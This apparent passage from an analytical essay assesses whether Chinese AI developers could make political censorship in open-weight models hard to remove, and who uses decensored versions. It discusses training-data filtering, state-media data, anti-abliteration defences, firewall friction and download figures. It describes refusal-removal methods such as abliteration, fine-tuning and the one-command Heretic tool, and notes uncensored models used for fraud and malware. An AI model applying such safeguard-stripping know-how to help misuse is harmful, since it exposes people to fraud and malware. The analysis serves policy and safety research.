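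Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using facts that someone gives it. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* did well on questions about biological threats when the prompt included a passage with the answer. Adding a second safeguard made the models worse at using such passages, but no combination of safeguards withstood both fine-tuning and supplied text. A politically filtered model with a search tool could find and report what its training data left out, unless the developer also trained it to ignore or distort that material. R1 showed no sign of such training when it summarised censored articles.

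García-Ferrero and colleagues doubt that developers can remove a subject from modern training sets, calling this "extremely challenging in practice". They point out that the Qwen3 model they steered still contained a lot of information about the subjects it refused to discuss, including several points of view. Casademunt and colleagues also found hidden knowledge in other Qwen3 models.

These results show that Alibaba did not remove the facts, though it may have been able to. The keyword lists that Chinese companies reportedly use may have removed only the most obvious material. The experiments on biology and medicine show that thorough filtering is possible, at least for fairly small models and subjects with specialised vocabulary.

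Chinese politics is harder to isolate. The events of 1989 come up in biographies, novels, court cases and histories of other countries, in many languages, so a cautious filter would miss much of this and an aggressive one would remove a lot of useful text. Even small amounts of missed text can matter. Rathi and Radford mention that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, picked up some French from scattered phrases in English documents. They also found that removing more text than necessary could make up for an inaccurate classifier, as long as the model had enough training. A developer could therefore probably remove much of what a model knows about one event, but removing everything that reflects badly on the government would be much harder.

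### Filling the data with state media

A government can also add its own account of events to the training data. The *Nature* study by Waight and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 2 on state-scripted news and showed that this can work. This requires no safety research, and no AI company has to decide to do it, because models learn from whatever is on the web.

*The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) collects 118 million state media articles in 114 languages and compares them with web data of the kind used to train models. State media made up as much as 17.8% of the Uyghur text, though this figure covers state media in general and doesn't measure China's share. Among English-language state media pages, the share from outlets whose editorial line the government controls rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. A developer with no interest in politics would still train its model on this material.

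It is less clear whether any company adds such text on purpose. Ko suggests that DeepSeek may have used English-language state media, such as CGTN and China Daily, to promote Beijing's views abroad, but calls this speculative and cannot rule out other explanations. Gao and colleagues at Minzu University did train a model on official text, but their aim was to change its answers, not to make the change hard to undo.

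Training a model on state media does not erase facts that it learns elsewhere. O'Brien and colleagues filtered information about biological threats out of their training data and added false documents on the subject, expecting these to strengthen the effect of the filtering. The false documents gave no convincing improvement and often raised the models' scores on the subject. They may have made the models more familiar with biology in general, or contradicted one another too much to teach a consistent set of false beliefs.

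State media might succeed where those documents failed, because thousands of articles repeat the same account in the same terms. It would probably work best combined with filtering, because a model that has read only the official account has no other to give when someone removes its refusals. García-Ferrero and colleagues accept that steering would not be enough in that case. Someone would have to supply other accounts, through retraining or in the prompt. The most important open question for judging this defence is how much retraining that would take.

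### Withholding the weights

The surest way for a company to stop people altering a model is to offer it only as a hosted service. Users could still try to get round the restrictions with prompts, but they couldn't abliterate or fine-tune the model without the company's cooperation. The company could also fix weaknesses as it found them.

Withholding weights makes it harder for a government to spread its views. Liu and colleagues point out that restrictions in the weights go wherever the model goes. An open-weight model therefore takes its censorship to every foreign business that uses it unaltered, and most users probably never alter it. Closing the model would keep a minority of users from removing the censorship, but it would also reduce the number of people the censorship reaches.

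If every Chinese company stopped releasing weights, people could still use the models that are already public or choose open-weight models from other countries. But they could no longer decensor new Chinese models, and the old ones would become less useful as newer models improved and because their training data doesn't cover recent events.

A company's commercial reasons for releasing weights may matter more than whether it can make censorship hard to remove. The Interim Measures cover services offered to the public in mainland China, so Alibaba has little legal reason to care whether someone in Europe removes a model's political refusals. It also has little legal reason to add technical defences, which cost money and sometimes make the model less capable. That could change if the Chinese government began to hold companies responsible for altered copies of their models.

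### How much the published defences help censors

Publishing these defences probably helps censors more than publishing methods for removing refusals does. Companies can already add political refusals with ordinary training, but that training does not make them hard to remove from a model that anyone can alter. Safety researchers have published the main attempts to solve this problem, often with their code. *Deep Ignorance* also came with trained models, although O'Brien and colleagues withheld the data they had filtered out.

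The defences might also protect censorship by accident. A Chinese company might adopt something like INSEP to keep its model from helping with crime. If political and safety refusals partly share a mechanism, as some evidence suggests, this could make the political refusals harder to remove too.

How much this research helps censors depends on the defence. Keyword filtering and state media predate it, and companies don't need it to withhold their weights. Safeguards against fine-tuning do come from published research, but they work badly. Censors probably gain most from the work on precise filtering, which shows how to do it efficiently and how long the effect lasts, and, if the results hold up, from the newest defences against abliteration.

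Publication also exposes defences that don't work. Brugere and colleagues acknowledge that their results could help an attacker choose a target, but they judged it worse to let developers rely on weak protection. For political censorship, the benefit is that evaders learn which defences are weak, and the harm is that censors learn which to avoid. On the evidence so far, evaders have more to gain, because most of the defences outsiders have tested failed.

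Researchers could test these defences directly by training two versions of a medium-sized model, one on ordinary data and one on data with a political subject filtered out and state media added. They could train both to refuse the same political questions, protect half the copies of each with a defence such as INSEP, and then apply the usual decensoring methods to all of them. They could judge which defence protected the censorship best by how many accurate facts each method recovered and how much retraining it took.

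Researchers could check whether Chinese companies already do this by repeating the tests by Casademunt and colleagues on each new generation of a company's models. They would need a comparison set of equally obscure but uncensored events in Chinese history, because a model may know little about minor events in general. If each generation did better on the uncensored events but recovered fewer facts about the censored ones, even after honesty fine-tuning, the company would probably be filtering its training data more thoroughly. If the facts were still there but abliteration and fine-tuning had become less effective, the more likely explanation would be a defence added after pretraining.

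## Who gets to use a decensored model

Even if decensoring keeps working on future models, it only helps people who can get an altered copy of a model and run it. Cyberey and Evans had in mind a dissident in an oppressive country. But Chinese speakers abroad and foreign companies can get and run a decensored model far more easily than people in China, though they may also need one less.

### Why small obstacles matter

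In *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission* (2017), the political scientist Margaret Roberts distinguishes three kinds of censorship in China. Fear means threatening to punish people for what they say, friction means making information slower or more expensive to get, and flooding means burying it under propaganda and distractions. Roberts argues that the government uses fear mostly against prominent people, such as journalists and activists, while friction burdens everyone else.

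Her main example of friction is the Great Firewall. Anyone with a virtual private network (VPN), which routes a connection through another country, can get past it, but surveys found that only about 3% to 5% of urban residents used one. Of the people who knew they could get past the firewall but didn't, many said they had no reason to, didn't know how, or found it too much bother, and very few said they were afraid.

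A post in the forum thread *Северная Корея и Китай в действии, в РФ* gives more detail from a 2015 survey in Roberts's book. Of the urban residents surveyed, 60% had used the internet, and 52% of those users, or about 31% of everyone surveyed, knew that the firewall existed and could be bypassed. Only 5% of everyone surveyed had ever bypassed it, roughly one in six of those who knew it was possible.

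These figures are old, and VPN use may have changed. But running a decensored model takes more effort than installing a VPN, so if Roberts is right, few people in China will run one even if nobody tries to stop them.

### Getting a copy in China

The first obstacle is that China blocks Hugging Face, where most decensored models appear. L-Squared reported in *Hugging Face Blocked! “Self-Castrating” China’s ML Development* (2023) that people in China needed a VPN to reach the site. More recently, users in China also lost access to Hugging Face Spaces, according to the forum thread *Hf.space has been blocked in China*. Spaces lets people try a model in a browser, so they could have used one without a powerful computer.

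Users can get around the block through HF-Mirror, a Chinese copy of the site that works without a VPN. The mirror doesn't support logins, so to download a model that requires permission, a user has to log in on the official site, request access, copy an access token, and then download the model from the mirror using the command line.

Some decensored models require a login, including *Qwen3-14B-abliterated* by huihui_ai, one of the most prolific makers of such models. The model's page points to a copy on Ollama, which would let anyone who can reach Ollama's servers avoid the login.

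Software can also steer users towards Chinese sites. Xinference, a program for running models, switches to ModelScope, Alibaba's model-sharing site, when a computer's language is set to Simplified Chinese (*Download Sources*). Users who don't change this default get only the models ModelScope is willing to host. It is unclear how many decensored models that includes. The largest count so far, 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), did not cover ModelScope or Gitee, another Chinese platform.

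Once someone has a copy, though, it is hard to take away. A downloaded model runs without an internet connection and can be passed on by memory stick, whereas a VPN has to work every time someone uses it. Copies also spread quickly online. 10a Labs found 3,471 original "uncensored" models on Hugging Face between January 2024 and March 2026, along with 8,164 compressed versions, most of them made by people other than the original models' creators. One account that had published 936 of the compressed versions later disappeared from the site, but copies of its models remained available elsewhere.

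A decensored model is less useful to people who already have a VPN, since they can read Wikipedia or foreign newspapers directly. It would be most useful to someone who has no other way past the firewall and gets a copy from a mirror site or a friend.

### Running the model

The next obstacle is hardware. huihui_ai's *deepseek-r1-abliterated* comes in sizes from 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, all based on the smaller distilled models. The files are 1.1 to 43 gigabytes, so many laptops can run the smaller ones. R1 1776 comes only in the 70-billion-parameter size and the full size. Ollama lists a copy of the full model compressed to 2 bits per parameter, which still needs about 240 gigabytes of graphics memory to run entirely on graphics cards, or ten high-end consumer cards with 24 gigabytes each.

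The models that fit on an ordinary computer are also less reliable, as Casademunt and colleagues found with an abliterated 8-billion-parameter model. Compressing a model can also bring back refusals. R1 1776 went back to refusing political questions when compressed to 8 bits per parameter, and a 43-gigabyte file for a 70-billion-parameter model has only about 5.

The obstacles overlap, which affects how many people get past them and who those people are. Suppose 5% of people can reach the download site and 20% own a good enough computer. If the two were unrelated, 1% of people would have both, but if everyone who could reach the site also had the computer, 5% would. Roberts found that the people who evaded the firewall were richer, younger, better educated and more interested in foreign politics. These people probably also own better computers, so the figure in this example would be nearer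 5% than 1%. However, nearly all of the benefit would go to an elite that already had other ways to get information.

Roberts also found exceptions. She and a colleague believe that people in mainland China downloaded millions of VPNs when the government suddenly blocked Instagram during protests in Hong Kong. Some went on to use Twitter, Facebook and Wikipedia. VPN use also rose after the 2015 Tianjin explosion. A decensored model wouldn't help much in a new crisis, because its training data would predate the event, but it could still provide background on earlier protests or accidents.

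### Legal risk

There seems to be no public case of Chinese authorities punishing someone for privately running a decensored model. The Interim Measures cover services offered to the public, so they do not obviously apply to someone running a model on their own laptop. Offering the model to others through an app or posting its answers on social media would be different.

Other laws are vague enough to cause concern. Roberts notes that China's speech laws could apply to a wide range of people, although the authorities rarely punish ordinary users. An ethnic unity law that took effect in mid-2026 is broader still. Lopez and Ottinger (2026) write in *AI and The Ethnic Unity Law* that it can make anyone who undermines ethnic unity liable, including foreigners abroad, "at least on paper". Publishing a decensored model's answers about Xinjiang or Tibet might well count as undermining ethnic unity.

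Makers of these models leave the risk to users. On its R1 page, huihui_ai tells users to comply with local laws and holds them "solely responsible for any consequences". Dissidents and journalists have the most to gain from a decensored model, but they probably also face the most danger because the authorities already watch them. For most other people, inconvenience is likely to be a bigger obstacle than the law.

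### The habit of using hosted services

Most people in China who use AI do so through an app, so edits to downloadable weights don't affect the model they use. Ruwitch (2026), reporting for NPR, cites estimates from the research firm QuestMobile that more than 73.5 million people used Alibaba's Qwen app on 7 February 2026. ByteDance's Doubao passed 144 million daily users after a promotion during the state broadcaster's Lunar New Year gala.

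These were peaks, and use fell after the holiday, but they show how people choose an AI service. Alibaba attracted users with free milk tea, and one delivery driver told Ruwitch he took the tea and went back to Doubao. A decensored model has no such promotion and takes more work to set up. By comparison, huihui_ai's versions of R1 have had 672,800 downloads on Ollama worldwide over more than a year.

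Many users may also not realise that anything is missing. Roberts found that only half of China's urban internet users knew the Great Firewall existed. Censorship is even harder to notice when a chatbot gives a fluent official answer than when a website won't load.

### Evidence of use inside China

There is no reliable count of people in China who run decensored models, and the best evidence is indirect. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on GitHub, a code-sharing site, that used uncensored models. Of these, 109 used models by huihui_ai. Those 109 applications had more stars, GitHub's version of a like, than any other group whose model 10a Labs could identify, and they included popular Chinese-language chat apps.

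This shows demand among Chinese speakers, but not where they live. It may understate the number of Chinese-language applications, because GitHub shows only the first 1,000 results of a search. But an application on GitHub may have few or no users.

There is also little evidence that users are interested in politics. General chatbots made up 37% of the applications, while cybersecurity tools and document processing made up 16% each. Others were for sexual role-play or coding. 10a Labs judged a quarter of the applications to be explicitly malicious, such as those designed for fraud or writing malware. It had no category for people seeking censored news or history. Some people may use a general chatbot for that, but on GitHub it is much easier to find people like the criminal in Cyberey and Evans's example than people like the dissident. A language model classified the applications and nobody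 checked its accuracy, so the percentages are approximate.

### Chinese speakers abroad

Chinese speakers outside China can download any model they like and use American services, but they still encounter some censorship. Pan and Xu found that American models, too, refused more political questions in Chinese than in English. Lantern, summarising a 2024 paper by Ahmed, suggests that ChatGPT's answers to prompts in Simplified Chinese extend China's censorship to the diaspora.

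American models probably behave this way because of their training data, which abliteration does not change. A decensored Qwen might not do better, since Alibaba's models also learned from Chinese text. People in this group might gain more from asking in English, if they can, or from a model that can search foreign sources.

A decensored model could be more useful for activism. In tests by Liu and colleagues, even American models sometimes refused to help with lawful political activity set in China, so an exile writing a petition for people in Shanghai might have reason to use a decensored one. Running it privately would also keep the petition off a company's servers. It is unknown whether exiles do this.

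### Foreign companies that build on Chinese models

The largest group with easy access to decensored models is outside China, and many of its members have no particular interest in Chinese politics. In October 2026, CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find* reported that people had downloaded Qwen more than 3 billion times, and that Airbnb and Uber used it. Fortune's *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (2026) reported that Alibaba had released more than 460 open models, and that others had made over 300,000 derivatives of them.

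Hugging Face counted 3 billion downloads of Alibaba's Qwen models in six months, compared with 418 million for Google's open models and 227 million for Meta's (Zhang, 2026, *Alibaba’s open-source AI model Qwen overtakes Meta, Google to claim top spot*). That lead is too large to dismiss, although downloads are a poor measure of users because automated systems may fetch the same model many times. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* also warns that adoption of open models is inherently hard to measure.

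ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI* (2026) recounts that when Baidu launched Ernie Bot in 2023, people worried that censorship would hold Chinese models back, but that DeepSeek and other companies later built models that could compete worldwide. Stanford HAI attributes the appeal of DeepSeek's models to their being free to use and adapt, fairly cheap to run and good enough for many purposes. Lowy Institute's *The quiet rise of Chinese AI inside Western companies* also cites cost as the reason companies choose Chinese models, and mentions that Qwen is one of 13 models that Airbnb uses. Censorship of topics such as Tiananmen may never affect a company that only wants a model to sort customer messages.

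Chinese models have lost some customers because of censorship. The Decoder's *China exports state propaganda with low cost open source AI models* describes how the AI assistant from Boox, an e-book reader maker, began blocking terms such as "Winnie the Pooh", a nickname critics use for Xi Jinping. After complaints, Boox dropped the Chinese model behind the assistant.

IANS's *Chinese AI models lack credible data due to censorship* (2026), summarising an article from East Asia Forum, gives further evidence of distrust. Most large companies still buy AI from American providers or run it on American cloud platforms, where Chinese models are less common. Estimated downloads of DeepSeek's app fell from about 14 million a month in 2025 (171 million in total) to 6 million a month in the first half of 2026 (35 million in total). The fall may have more to do with competition than censorship, and it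 concerns a hosted app rather than the open weights.

Companies that adopt a Chinese model may keep its censorship without meaning to. Ito and Takaguchi (2025), in *Exporting Ideologies via AI*, found that some models retrained by Japanese companies still gave answers that were politically correct by Chinese standards. In tests for the Swedish Psychological Defence Agency's *Guided Intelligence*, developers who built on Chinese models struggled to remove the official guidance. Ordinary retraining for a business purpose therefore does not reliably decensor a model, so these companies can use published decensoring methods and tests.

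### How many choose a decensored version

Ollama's download counts allow a rough comparison between DeepSeek-R1 and its decensored versions, although the figures come from slightly different dates.

| Model on Ollama | Downloads |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, original | 78.2 million |
| DeepSeek-R1, abliterated by huihui_ai | 672,800 |
| R1 1776 | 405,500 |
| R1 1776, abliterated by huihui_ai | 964 |

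Together, the decensored versions have been downloaded about 1.4% as often as *DeepSeek-R1*. The true share is somewhat higher because other people have published altered copies too. A count of repositories gives a similar figure for Qwen. 10a Labs found 12,360 repositories related to uncensored models, 38% of them based on Chinese models, and about 80% of those on Qwen. That makes roughly 3,750 Qwen repositories, or 1.3% of Qwen's 300,000 derivatives. The vast majority of people who download these models seem to use the censored versions.

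In the table, huihui_ai's abliterated R1 has more downloads than Perplexity's retrained one, even though Perplexity is a well-known company and huihui_ai calls its own method "crude". This is most likely because huihui_ai offers versions small enough to run on a laptop. Abliteration, a published method, is cheap enough for one developer to apply to dozens of models. huihui_ai has done so, and its versions of Qwen3 have been downloaded 175,300 times.

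Before November 2025, people needed to know something about a model's internals to abliterate it. Then a free tool called Heretic reduced the work to one command. 10a Labs found that the number of new uncensored models rose from about 89 a month to 338 a month.

Use followed supply less closely. New applications built on uncensored models rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025, and the increase sped up months before Heretic appeared. 10a Labs links the increase to Ollama, which made the models much easier to install. This fits Roberts's account of friction. Making decensored models easier to run may help users more than improving the methods used to create them.

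### Models from other countries

Nearly all the work on removing state censorship concerns Chinese models. In 10a Labs' count, only 1% of repositories were based on models from countries outside China and the West, such as South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. huihui_ai's list includes a version of Falcon 3, an Emirati model, with 1,618 downloads. But the method used targets refusals in general, and there is no sign that anyone made this version to get around political censorship.

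The same list has no version of YandexGPT or GigaChat, the main Russian models, and there seems to be no well-known project to decensor either. This may be because few people outside Russia build on them. The methods should work on any open-weight model, but someone would need to write test questions about Russian censorship first.

### Whether decensoring helps China's AI industry

If censorship puts off some foreign customers, removing it could help China's AI industry, which the government wants to promote. A company that rejected Qwen because of its answers about Taiwan might accept a decensored version. Alibaba would gain another user and the government would have another success to advertise, while nothing would change for people using AI in China.

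The Chinese government values adoption of the country's models abroad. Tan (2026), in *China wants the world to use its AI*, reports that Xi Jinping promoted Chinese open-source models to other countries at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026. Zhang's article in *Global Times*, a state newspaper, presented Qwen's downloads as a success despite American export controls. Perplexity is one company that adopted a Chinese model because it could be decensored.

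But the download figures suggest that such cases are rare. If decensored copies make up between 1% and 2% of downloads, Chinese models would be almost as widespread without them. Most foreign users are already using Qwen as Alibaba released it, not choosing between a decensored Qwen and an American model. As Liu and colleagues point out, Qwen's restrictions come with it. For these users, decensoring removes some of the government's influence without gaining Alibaba a new customer.

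Chinese officials also don't seem to see every foreign user as a gain. Tan reports that regulators were discussing whether to restrict overseas access to the most advanced models, though their concern seems to be giving away technology rather than people removing censorship.

A harder version of the objection is that if foreign companies can remove a model's censorship themselves, Alibaba has less reason to release an uncensored version for export. Without decensoring, large customers might have pressed for one, and it could have reached far more people than R1 1776 did. However, Alibaba became the most downloaded developer of open models without offering such a version, so customers' complaints have evidently put little pressure on it so far.
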